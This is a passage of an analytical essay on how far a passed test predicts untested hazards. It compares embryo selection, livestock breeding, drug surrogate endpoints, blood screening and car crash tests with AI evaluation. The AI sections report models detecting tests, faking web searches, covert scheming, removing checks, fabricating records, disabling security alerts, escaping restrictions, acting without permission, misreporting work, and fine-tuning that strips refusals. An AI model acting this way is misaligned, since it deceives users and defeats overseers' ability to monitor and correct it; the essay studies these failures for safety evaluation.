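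Choosing by one score can also change other traits, because a single variant often affects several of them, which geneticists call pleiotropy. Turley and colleagues calculate that choosing an embryo for educational attainment raises the child's risk of bipolar disorder from 1.0% to 1.16%, or one extra case for every 625 children. If people develop the disorder when a normally distributed predisposition passes some threshold, a shift of only about 0.06 standard deviations would produce that increase.

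Parents could reduce this side effect by choosing an embryo that scores well on both traits, though they would often have to give up the embryo with the best education score. Some of the extra risk would remain, because the score for bipolar disorder is less accurate than the one for education. Parents also can't screen for side effects that nobody has discovered, and Turley and colleagues point out that most links between variants and traits are still unknown.

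The side effects of embryo selection may grow as genetic scores become more accurate, because a more accurate score also selects more strongly for correlated traits. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev simulated a score for education as accurate as the genetic evidence allows. Using this score to choose from ten embryos multiplied the risk of bipolar disorder by about 1.4. Gusev concedes that the real effect may be smaller, because genetic correlations between traits can be weaker among siblings than in the whole population.

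Defenders of screening reply that side effects are more often good than bad. In *Polygenic Health Index, General Health, and Pleiotropy*, Widen, Lello and colleagues (2022) combined the scores for 20 diseases into one index, giving more weight to diseases that shorten life more. They tested it on about 40,000 older British adults with known medical histories by repeatedly picking the person with the best index from five chosen at random. The people picked had significantly lower rates of 15 of the 20 diseases than the whole group, and no disease was significantly more common. Coronary artery disease and type 2 diabetes were more than 40% rarer. A test on 21,539 pairs of siblings also showed no clear increase in any disease, although it gave little information about the rarer ones.

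Some of the team came from Genomic Prediction, which sells embryo screening, but the results are plausible. Diseases such as diabetes and heart disease share causes, so lowering the risk of one tends to lower the risk of the other.

The index was much less informative about diseases it left out. Widen and colleagues checked 11 of these, including lung cancer, leukaemia and osteoporosis. For eight, they found no significant difference in the index between people with and without the disease. For the other three, healthy people had a higher average index in at least one sex, though with that many comparisons one such result could easily be chance. A good index therefore seems to have been harmless for the other diseases but nearly uninformative about most of them. That supports the strict view more than the opposing one, even though the index combined 20 predictions.

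The Astral Codex Ten post *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* makes a different argument for screening. Its author, who declares a conflict of interest, asks whether parents whose child got into Harvard would be upset to learn that academic ability goes with a slightly higher risk of anorexia. If not, the author argues, they should not object to the same trade when they choose an embryo. This is a good argument for tolerating a small side effect that parents know about, but it doesn't show how large the unknown ones are.

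Parents can have an embryo scored again. According to the same post, customers of Genomic Prediction could send its raw genetic data to another company, Nucleus, for predictions of height and IQ. In ten years, parents could apply a better score to the same data, which might help them choose among any embryos they had kept frozen. But it could not undo the choice of the child they already had, or reveal the traits themselves, which appear only as the child grows up. *Polygenic risk score for embryo selection* warns that the outcomes will not be known for decades.

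### Livestock

Animal breeders do see the results of their choices, and they have a formula for the side effects. If they select parents on trait 1, the next generation also changes on trait 2, by an amount called the correlated response:

correlated response in trait 2 = i × h₁ × h₂ × r × σ₂

Here i is the intensity of selection, or how far the chosen parents are above average on trait 1, in standard deviations. Each h is the square root of a trait's heritability, the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences. The genetic correlation r measures how far the two traits share genetic causes, and σ₂ is the standard deviation of trait 2. The corresponding formula for choosing among AI models has no h terms, because the buyer gets the chosen model itself rather than its offspring.

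Suppose a breeder keeps the best 10% of cattle for milk yield, which makes the selection intensity, i, about 1.75. Suppose also that heritability is 25% for yield and 4% for fertility, and that the genetic correlation between them is −0.4. In one generation, yield rises by 0.44 standard deviations and fertility falls by 0.07, which a farmer would hardly notice. After ten such generations, fertility would be 0.7 standard deviations lower. These figures are invented, but similar ones are common in dairy cattle research.

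American Holstein dairy cows followed this pattern. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* reports that annual milk yield rose by 79% between 1964 and 2004, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg per cow. By 2004, cows also took about 30 days longer to conceive. Changes in feed or housing probably did not cause the delay, because the University of Minnesota had kept two groups of Holsteins under the same conditions since 1964, and only the group bred for yield followed the national trend in milk and fertility. The unselected group did not change in either. Few other examples of single-trait selection have such a good control.

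Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, collected more than 100 references on such effects in chickens, turkeys, pigs and dairy cattle. The worst effects appeared in meat birds, which breeders had selected almost entirely for body weight. Male turkeys became so heavy that they injured the hens when mating, so breeders switched to artificial insemination. In one experiment, 72.1% of turkeys from a line bred for weight died when researchers exposed them to a bacterial disease, compared with 43.6% of turkeys from an unselected line.

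Another experiment compared a commercial chicken strain from 1991 with a line that had been bred at random since 1957. By six weeks, 9.7% of the modern birds had died, against 2.2% of the older line. A disorder of leg-bone growth affected 47.5% of the modern birds and 1.2% of the others. But the two lines came from different original flocks, so part of the difference may have existed before selective breeding began.

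The evidence on cattle is less consistent than the Holstein history suggests. In the most striking trial that Rauw and colleagues cite, which had only 20 animals, cows bred for yield took 217 days after calving to become pregnant again, while unselected cows took 74. In a trial with 1,056 cows, the figures were 110 and 99 days. A third trial, with 625 cows, showed no significant difference in the trend over the years. Some disorders, such as ovarian cysts, seemed slightly less common in cows with high yields.

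Genetic correlations come either from pleiotropy, as in embryos, or from linkage, in which genes for two traits lie close together on a chromosome and so tend to be inherited together. Rauw and colleagues also favour a broader explanation, that an animal has limited energy and nutrients. If breeding directs more of them to growth or milk, less is left for fighting infection or recovering from stress. On this account, the traits that breeders leave out of their goals will probably suffer first, because selection does not protect them.

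With a trade-off of this kind, a good result on the selected trait would be a reason to worry about the others. It is less clear that AI models face one. A model's general ability and its resistance to misuse do not have to depend on the same limited resource, and although some correlations between safety scores are negative, others are strongly positive.

Breeders can measure fertility in each new generation, so they could detect the damage and select against it. The Nordic countries had included fertility in their breeding goals since 1994, according to *Variance components and correlations of female fertility traits in Chinese Holstein population*, and the United States introduced a national evaluation of daughters' pregnancy rates in 2003. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* reports that American pregnancy rates have improved since 2000, through better management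 as well as breeding. The improvement was slow, and Rauw and colleagues estimate that a change in a breeding programme takes five to ten years to alter the trend in commercial herds.

### Medicines

Drug trials often measure a substitute, called a surrogate endpoint, because the outcome that patients care about is rare or takes years to appear. For example, a trial can measure blood pressure instead of counting strokes.

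In the 1980s, many doctors treating heart attack survivors used extra heartbeats as a surrogate for the risk of sudden death. Survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly than those without them, and drugs such as encainide and flecainide could suppress the beats, so it seemed that the drugs would save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this directly. Its investigators first gave each patient a drug and checked whether it met the surrogate standard of removing at least 80% of the extra beats. Only patients who met that standard entered the main comparison, which randomly assigned them to continue the drug or take a placebo. The investigators expected so little harm that they originally planned a one-sided statistical test, designed to detect only a benefit.

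The investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide in 1989. According to the final report by Echt and colleagues (1991), 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). The investigators kept testing a third drug, moricizine, until 1991. In its first two weeks of use, 17 of 665 patients died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it.

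The drugs slow the electrical signals that make the heart beat. In a heart scarred by an earlier attack, a slowed signal can circle through the damaged muscle and set off a fatal rhythm. The drugs therefore suppressed the harmless-looking beats that doctors were counting but raised the risk of a much rarer and more dangerous rhythm.

The extra beats had been a real sign of danger and remained somewhat useful as one. A later analysis of the trial by Goldstein and colleagues (1995) found that patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had fewer deaths from abnormal rhythms than patients whose beats were hard to suppress. The response to a drug thus helped identify patients at lower risk, even though continuing the drug put them in more danger. MacDermott's distinction between selecting models with a test and training them to pass it rests on the same difference between measuring a sign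 of risk and changing it.

The statistician Ross Prentice (1989) stated when a surrogate can fully replace the real outcome. Once doctors know the surrogate's value, knowing which treatment a patient received should tell them nothing more about the outcome:

P(death | surrogate, treatment) = P(death | surrogate)

Suppression of extra beats, the surrogate in CAST, fell far short of this condition. Among patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, those who kept taking the drugs were more than twice as likely to die as those who did not. A surrogate fails the condition whenever the treatment also affects the outcome by another route, and almost every drug has some effects of that kind.

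In practice, researchers use a less demanding test. They collect many randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the real outcome, and check whether treatments that improved the surrogate more also improved the outcome more. Blood pressure does well on this test because several types of drug that lower it also prevent strokes. A correlation between surrogate and outcome across patients is not enough, because it can exist even when the treatment has no effect on the outcome.

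Strong evidence from earlier trials may not apply to a drug that works in a new way. Torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol by 72% and lowered "bad" cholesterol by 25%, and the case for lowering bad cholesterol was already strong. But in a trial of about 15,000 people (Barter et al., 2007), 93 people died on torcetrapib and 59 died without it. The drug also raised blood pressure, which may explain some of the harm.

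For AI developers, the equivalent of the many randomised trials would be a collection of training methods, each measured for its effect on both a test score and behaviour outside the test. Anthropic has made a small start with experiments on Claude, in which two methods improved the same test score equally but only one improved the broader measures.

A drug can be tested as often as someone will fund a trial, since every batch contains the same molecule. Doctors discovered the harm through such testing, after the drugs were already in use. Flecainide is still prescribed for some rhythm disorders in people with otherwise healthy hearts, because the findings from CAST applied to a particular group of patients.

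### Blood

From the early 1970s, American blood banks tested donations for hepatitis B, a virus that damages the liver. The test detected a protein from the surface of the virus, and the banks discarded blood that contained it. Patients still developed hepatitis after transfusions. Feinstone and colleagues (1975) examined 22 patients whose illness was not hepatitis B, and none of them had hepatitis A, the only other hepatitis virus then known. Doctors called the disease "non-A, non-B hepatitis" for the next 14 years.

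The blood had passed an accurate test for hepatitis B. That test detects a surface protein of the virus, which does not appear in blood infected only with another virus, so no improvement to the test would have revealed the second hazard. The strict view concerns cases like this, where more prompts or a better grader would not help.

Antibodies to the core of the hepatitis B virus did provide some warning of non-A, non-B hepatitis, which was caused by a virus not yet identified. People who have had hepatitis B usually carry these antibodies long after they recover, and such donors could pass the surface test. Koziol and colleagues (1986) followed 481 patients who had received transfusions. Non-A, non-B hepatitis developed in 11.9% of the 193 who had received any blood with core antibodies, but in only 4.2% of the 288 who had received only blood without them. The second group's rate was about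 43% lower than the 7.3% rate across all 481 patients.

The likely reason is that both viruses spread through blood, so someone exposed to one, for instance by sharing needles, was more likely to have been exposed to the other. The core test detected a history of exposure, a shared cause of both infections, while the surface test detected a current infection with one virus. In 1986 and 1987, American blood banks began using the core test and a test of liver damage to screen for non-A, non-B hepatitis, before anyone had identified the virus that caused it.

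This is the best support in any of the five fields for treating a pass as evidence about an unknown hazard, but more than half of the risk remained. Blood banks could rely on the core test without identifying the virus, but only because researchers had followed patients and counted how many fell ill.

Choo and colleagues at the biotechnology company Chiron identified hepatitis C in 1989, and a test for antibodies to it soon followed. Harvey Alter and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health had kept frozen blood from transfusion patients and their donors for years. They applied the new test to this blood and found that all 15 patients with chronic non-A, non-B hepatitis had developed antibodies to hepatitis C. In many cases they also found an infected donor. A blood sample doesn't change in response to a new test, so the results applied directly to transfusions from years before.

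Donahue and colleagues (1992) used stored samples from heart surgery patients to measure how the risk of hepatitis C from transfusions had fallen. The risk per unit of blood was 0.45% before the indirect tests, 0.19% while blood banks used them, and 0.03% after they introduced the direct test. The indirect tests don't explain all of the first fall, because blood banks had also become stricter about donors in response to AIDS. The second fall shows how much the direct test added.

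Stored blood could be tested for things that nobody had thought to look for when it was collected. Seeff and colleagues (2000) tested samples taken from 8,568 American military recruits between 1948 and 1954 and found hepatitis C antibodies in 17 of them. Retesting could help doctors find people who had received infected blood, but it could not undo the transfusions, and for decades doctors had no reliable cure to offer.

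### Cars

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has rated cars in a frontal crash test since 1995. In the test, a car travelling at 40 miles per hour hits a barrier that overlaps 40% of the car's width. By 2012 nearly every new car did well, but people were still dying in frontal crashes. The institute had found that almost a quarter of the frontal crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries in cars with good ratings involved only a small part of the front.

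In 2012 the IIHS introduced a small-overlap test, in which 25% of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at the same speed. Of the first 11 cars tested, all midsize luxury models, two were rated "good", one "acceptable", four "marginal" and four "poor". The poor group included models from Mercedes, Audi and Lexus.

The difference in overlap mattered because the strongest parts at the front of a car are two long beams under the bonnet, which absorb much of the energy of a crash. With a 40% overlap, the barrier hits one of the beams, but with 25% it can miss both and drive the front wheel back towards the driver's feet. One of the two good cars was made by Volvo, which had been running similar tests of its own since the late 1980s.

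By 2016, according to the IIHS, 13 manufacturers had responded by changing the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a good rating. But the test had covered only the driver's side. In 2016 the institute ran it on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had good driver-side ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The barrier pushed 13 inches further into the RAV4's cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's.

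Crashes on the two sides of a car are about as similar as a tested hazard and an untested one can be, yet a car's result on the driver's side did not reliably predict how well it protected the passenger. Two of the seven cars had visibly different structures on the left and right. The other five looked symmetrical, but most of them protected the passenger less than the driver. Manufacturers had strengthened the side that the institute tested, perhaps because reinforcing both sides would have added weight and cost.

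This is strong evidence for the third view, that a pass means less when the maker has worked towards the test. The ratings are still useful. The IIHS has found that drivers of cars rated good in the older 40% test are about 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. Designing for the test saved lives in the kind of crash it simulated and in similar ones. The Tucson also shows that a maker can satisfy a test with a change that protects people the test doesn't cover.

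The IIHS destroys each car it tests, but it can buy an identical one and crash it differently, as it did in 2016. After it announced passenger-side ratings, 10 of the first 13 midsize cars it tested earned a good rating. Those improvements reached only new cars, so owners of the older models still had weaker protection on the passenger side.

### How the fields compare with AI models

These cases help show which conditions make a pass informative, but they can't show how often a pass misleads people, since several became well known because something went wrong. The core antibody test gave a useful warning because it detected a shared cause and nobody had altered the blood to pass it. In CAST and the car tests, people had changed the measured result in ways that did not bring the same benefit elsewhere.

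Choosing among finished AI models resembles choosing blood or embryos, while training a model against a test resembles redesigning a car for a particular crash. A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem that blood and crash tests don't have but emissions tests have had. In 2015 regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected a laboratory test and cut pollution during it. But a developer that has kept a checkpoint can run a new test on the same model without destroying it, much as Alter's team could return to its frozen samples.

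| Field | Source of correlation between traits | Does the subject or its maker adapt to the test? | Do people observe the trait itself? | Is retesting possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryos | Variants that affect several traits | No; parents only choose | Only years later, in the child | Yes, from stored genetic data, but parents can't undo a birth |
| Livestock | Shared or neighbouring genes; limited energy | Yes; the population changes over generations | Yes, in each generation | Yes, in living animals and their offspring |
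| Medicines | Shared causes of the surrogate and the outcome; other effects of the drug | The molecule does not, but makers choose drugs that improve the surrogate | Yes, if a trial is large and long enough | Yes, in new patients |
| Blood | Shared routes of infection | No; blood banks only accept or reject | Yes, when recipients fall ill | Yes, if someone stored a sample |
| Cars | Shared structure and design habits | Yes; makers redesign for the test | Yes, in crash and death records | Yes, with an identical car |
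| AI models | Shared abilities, tendencies and training | Yes; developers may train against the test, and models may recognise it | Partly; rare harms and harms in private use are hard to see | Yes, if the developer kept the checkpoint |

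## What changes because a model checkpoint can be tested again

A checkpoint contains the whole model, so a developer that keeps one can run it at any time, give it a task and watch what it does. Parents who have an embryo's DNA rescored cannot observe behaviour directly in this way.

A developer can also copy the model exactly, so outside testers can work on one copy while its own staff use another. It can return a copy to the same point in a conversation thousands of times and count how often things go wrong from there. When somebody thinks of a new hazard, the developer can test models it finished years earlier for it. It can also give two versions the same tasks and, if the newer one is worse, bring back the older one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

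OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model trained for very long tasks. While staff had limited access to it, the model failed in ways that the existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, worked on the model's alignment, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

Copies also let outsiders check a developer's results. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine checkpoints from the middle of training as well as finished models, partly to find out whether training gave the models an incentive to work against their developers. The findings could help explain why a model passed a safety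 test. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but objects that it gives less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

### Repeating a test and adding one

Running an old test again is useful because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Most systems choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested the same small models five times on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. The scores varied enough that a researcher could reach a different conclusion from a different run.

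Repeats average out this kind of luck, but they can't remove the luck in which prompts the test happens to contain. If a test has m prompts and the developer runs each one k times, then

variance of the measured harm rate = B/m + W/(m × k)

Here B is the variance in harm rate between prompts, and W is the average variance among answers to the same prompt. More repeats shrink the second term towards zero but don't change the first.

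Suppose that, for one kind of prompt, a model never does harm on 90% of the prompts and does harm half the time on the other 10%, so its overall harm rate is 5%. The table gives the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, for four versions of a test.

| Version of the test | Answers scored | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, once each | 100 | 2.2 points |
| The same 100 prompts, 10 times each | 1,000 | 1.6 points |
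| The same 100 prompts, 1,000 times each | 100,000 | 1.5 points |
| 1,000 different prompts, once each | 1,000 | 0.7 points |

A thousand new prompts are worth more than a hundred thousand answers to old ones.

Repeating a test for hazard A adds almost no confidence that a model is safe from hazard B. At best, repetition would make the test detect every case of whatever cause the two hazards share. In the earlier calculation, if 10% of the models that are dangerous on B have that cause, raising the test's detection rate for it from 50% to 100% raises confidence about B only from 81% to 82%. Even that gain is optimistic, because a test whose prompts never trigger the shared cause will miss it every time.

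### Twenty untested hazards

Suppose that nobody has tested a model for 20 hazards, that each has a 2% chance of being present, and that they are independent of one another. The chance that the model has at least one is

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

Repeating a test for some other hazard leaves this figure at 33%. If the developer adds tests that rule out 10 of the 20, the figure falls to 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. The developer would have to rule out 15 to get it below 10%.

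Passing a real test doesn't completely rule out a hazard. The next table shows the case where the model passes all ten new tests, assuming that a model without a hazard always passes the test for it.

| Share of faulty models that each new test detects | Chance that at least one of the 20 hazards remains |
|---|---|
| 100% | 18% |
| 90% | 20% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 0% | 33% |

Ten mediocre tests achieve about half as much as ten perfect ones, which is still far more than any number of repeats.

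The assumption of independence matters more than the quality of the tests. If all 20 hazards came from a single cause, so that a model had either all of them or none, the chance of at least one would be only 2%, and one perfect test would show whether the model had them. Real hazards lie between these extremes. A developer that can run only a few new tests should therefore choose tests for the hazards that its existing results predict least accurately. In the experiments by Domingues and colleagues, those were deception and help with weapons.

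With ten perfect tests, the chance that at least one finds a fault is 18%. If one does, the developer may retrain the model, but that creates a new checkpoint, and the earlier passes apply only to the old one. The developer can repeat all ten tests on the new checkpoint fairly easily. It still has no direct evidence about the ten untested hazards, and the retraining may have made one of them more likely.

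### Replaying real conversations

Adding a test normally requires someone to think of the hazard first. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, which OpenAI made public in June, that partly avoids this requirement. The researchers take real conversations between users and an earlier model, remove identifying details and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders count the known kinds. After the release, the researchers run the same count on real traffic to check how accurate their predictions were.

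The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving users about the use of tools. They fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, but analysed the earlier releases with hindsight.

When the real rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's standard tests, made up of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Both figures cover only the kinds of forbidden content that both methods measure. Across all the tracked kinds, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

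The 54% supports Kaur's argument that results on test prompts may not carry over to real use. Although the tests targeted the hazards in question, a better or worse score hardly indicated whether the hazard would become rarer or more common in use.

The simulation could also reveal a fault that nobody had predicted. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, which the researchers call "calculator hacking". When they later simulated that model's release, their audit found the behaviour, so the same audit before the real release would have revealed it in time. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because it concerns one fairly common fault that the researchers already knew the model had.

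The simulation predicted the rates of misbehaviour less well than the direction in which they would change. For GPT-5.4, it beat a simple guess that nothing would change on only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average score was no better than that guess. It did better on the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, beating the guess on 8 of them. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, where it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Anyone who relied on that forecast would have thought the fault was almost gone. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated system and the real one, and estimate that without those differences the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold.

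Simulations can still miss rare hazards. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including at least one case. Old conversations also can't show what people will ask of a model with new abilities. The study covers only one company's models, looks mostly at single replies, and leaves out business customers and conversations with attached files.

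Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. With WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The researchers still correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on other systems. An unreleased model working on real systems could do the damage the test is meant to predict, so the researchers had another AI model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the imitator the original conversation, the matching code and examples of past responses.

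The digital bank Nubank makes a similar compromise with its customer service agents. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that the bank can simulate 100 conversations in under ten minutes and has caught failed tool calls before customers encountered them. But the simulations replace every tool that could change anything with an imitation, so they would miss a fault that appears only when an agent alters a real customer's records.

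OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors, which spend large amounts of computing power looking for ways to make a model misbehave. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), these auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. Because the auditors deliberately try to cause misbehavior, their findings show that a fault exists but not how often users will encounter it.

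### Models that recognise a test

All these methods work better if the model behaves as it would in real use. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labeled as tests at least 98.9% of the records in every group of standard tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations. The signs of a test were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. It labeled the simulated conversations as tests at a rate close to that for the real ones.

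GPT-5.2 can tell a test from real use when asked, but that doesn't show that it behaves differently as a result. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, relies on a study that looked for such a difference. According to Infobae, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Contrary to what most people would expect, all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

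The models' written reasoning suggests why. It mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, and was often wrong about what the test was for. Models respected warnings 61.3% of the time when they guessed that the test was about respecting them, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the test material, presumably because they treated the warning as an attack. Test awareness can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is.

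The same study found that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. That is reassuring for a buyer choosing among models, who needs only the order of the scores. It is much less useful to a developer with a fixed threshold. If two models both scored 50% and had the smallest and largest of the gaps above, one would respect warnings about 60% of the time in use and the other about 87%. The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, and the study covered only six models, so the link between scores and behaviour could be weaker than it looks.

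If a model misreads a test, a thousand more runs will only measure the wrong rate more precisely. With the checkpoint, testers can do better by running the same model on two versions of a task, one with the giveaways and one without, and comparing the results.

Test awareness also makes versions harder to compare. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that a new training method reduced covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information, from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. OpenAI warned that the models may also have become better at recognising tests, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

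A newer case is GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in late 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of test awareness. thezvi argues that tests become more misleading over time and concludes that OpenAI is losing ground. That may be right, but the Codex study shows that test awareness can also lower a score, so similar scores don't establish which model behaves better in use.

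### How a fixed test wears out

Answering test questions doesn't change a saved model's weights, so the model can't learn from the test. But the developer uses the results to decide how to train the next model. After enough rounds, a good score may show only that the developer has adapted to that set of questions.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) studied this problem in *The reusable holdout*. A holdout is data that researchers set aside to check a conclusion they have reached with other data. In one simulation, the answers were random, so no rule could predict them correctly more than 50% of the time. Dwork and colleagues built a rule from variables that seemed to predict the answers in both the main data and the holdout. The rule appeared to be right about 63% of the time on the holdout, because the holdout had helped to choose the rule and was no longer an independent check.

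Their remedy is to let researchers query the holdout only through a program. When a researcher asks how well a rule does, the program compares the rule's results on the main data and the holdout. If they roughly agree, it reports only the figure from the main data, which the researcher already has. If they differ, it reports the holdout figure with random noise added. Each answer reveals so little about the holdout that researchers can use it many more times. In the simulation with random answers, this kept the reported accuracy near the true 50%.

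A safety team could similarly tell the people who train a model only whether its result on a private test differs from what they expected. Developers may resist this because they usually want to read the failed answers and fix their causes. The method also protects only against adapting the model to the questions, not against models getting better at spotting tests. OpenAI warns that environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

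New questions deal with the first kind of wear and, if they are realistic enough, with some of the second. Replayed conversations have an advantage here because users supply new ones every day. Changing the questions would normally prevent comparisons between new models and old ones, but a developer that has kept its old checkpoints can run them on the new test too.

### Changes after the test

Businesses often fine-tune models, and this can weaken a model's safety even when the new training data are harmless. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on two collections of ordinary questions and answers, and in every combination the models then complied with harmful requests more often. The size of the increase was hard to predict. Two versions of Llama-3.2-1B whose training differed only in its random starting point complied with 73% and 82% of the requests.

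The effect isn't universal. In a later study from the same laboratory, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on five datasets. Safety generally declined early in training and then recovered. By the end, two models were about as safe as before, one was safer, and only Llama-3.2-1B was less safe on average.

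That study also found that testing an altered model again can be misleading. After training on multiple-choice questions, some models answered harmful requests with a single letter. An automatic judge labelled many of these answers unsafe, although a single letter doesn't help anyone do harm. A customer who fine-tunes a model still needs a new test, but someone should read a sample of the answers before trusting the score.

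A system can also change while its weights stay the same, because developers revise the standing instructions and users bring new tasks. In the GPT-5 series, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while a model was in use than it changed when the next model replaced it. Williams and colleagues caution that updates to the standing instructions may have caused some of this variation.

New tools and permissions can create hazards that could not have appeared when the model was tested. Infobae describes a case inside OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include the security alerts that a monitoring system sent through Slack, and turned them off. Testing the same checkpoint without giving it control over those alerts could not have revealed the problem.

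### What a later test can't undo

A new test can reveal what a model is like, but it can't undo what the model has already done. OpenAI added sycophancy tests after GPT-4o flattered users in April 2025, but these didn't help people who had already acted on the flattery. Keeping a model inside the company doesn't always prevent harm to others either. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes unreleased OpenAI models that broke into another company's database.

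Quick detection reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be working offline got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half more hours to stop the training run.

Withdrawal also depends on who holds the weights. When a model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can replace it for everyone within a day or so. Once the developer has published the weights, it can't recall other people's copies. Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ* reports that Altman gave this as a reason for delaying an open model in July 2025. Someone could still find a new hazard in such a model and warn its users, but each user would decide whether to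 stop using it.

Publishing a model's weights also makes it easier for others to remove the safe behavior that earned it a pass. Fraser and colleagues cite an experiment by Lermen and Rogers-Smith in which cheap training on harmful examples cut the refusal rate of Meta's Llama 2 chat models from 100% to about 1%. Developers therefore have a stronger reason to test for additional hazards before publishing weights.

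### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026 that, after internal safety tests, OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Mint's account of that report, the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, relied on outside tools when that was unsafe and failed to tell users accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

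The model had also become less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, the tendency to slack off when a task becomes difficult. The two results may be connected, since a model that keeps trying has more occasions to go beyond what the user allowed. If so, a good score on a laziness test would have been a reason to worry about unauthorised actions, with a likelihood ratio below 1. OpenAI avoided mistaking that score for reassurance because it tested for both behaviours.

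The case shows that a developer can act on a bad result before releasing a model. It is not evidence about untested hazards, because OpenAI found these faults with tests designed to look for such behaviour.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed nearly two months later. Bloomberg reports in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) that in the meantime OpenAI had briefly paused training its most capable systems, then resumed with internet access cut off. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had also begun to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

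GPT-6.2 Astra came after GPT-6.1 Astra, but that order doesn't establish that it is the same model with its faults repaired. OpenAI could have trained the shelved GPT-6.1 further, returned to an earlier checkpoint or used a separate training run. The main comparisons that thezvi quotes from OpenAI's system card are with GPT-6 Astra, the earlier released model, so they don't show whether GPT-6.2 does better than GPT-6.1 on permission or honest reporting. They do show that GPT-6.2 is more likely than GPT-6 to leave out known obstacles when it describes its work. According to the system card, OpenAI also found in testing that GPT-6.2 had become easier to jailbreak, and it partly solved the problem by adjusting which high-risk requests the model refuses.

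A better score from GPT-6.2 Astra would be weaker evidence of safety if OpenAI made it by training the shelved GPT-6.1 model on scenarios like those that model had failed. If OpenAI kept the GPT-6.1 checkpoint, it could compare the two models directly by running both on tests that neither was trained on.
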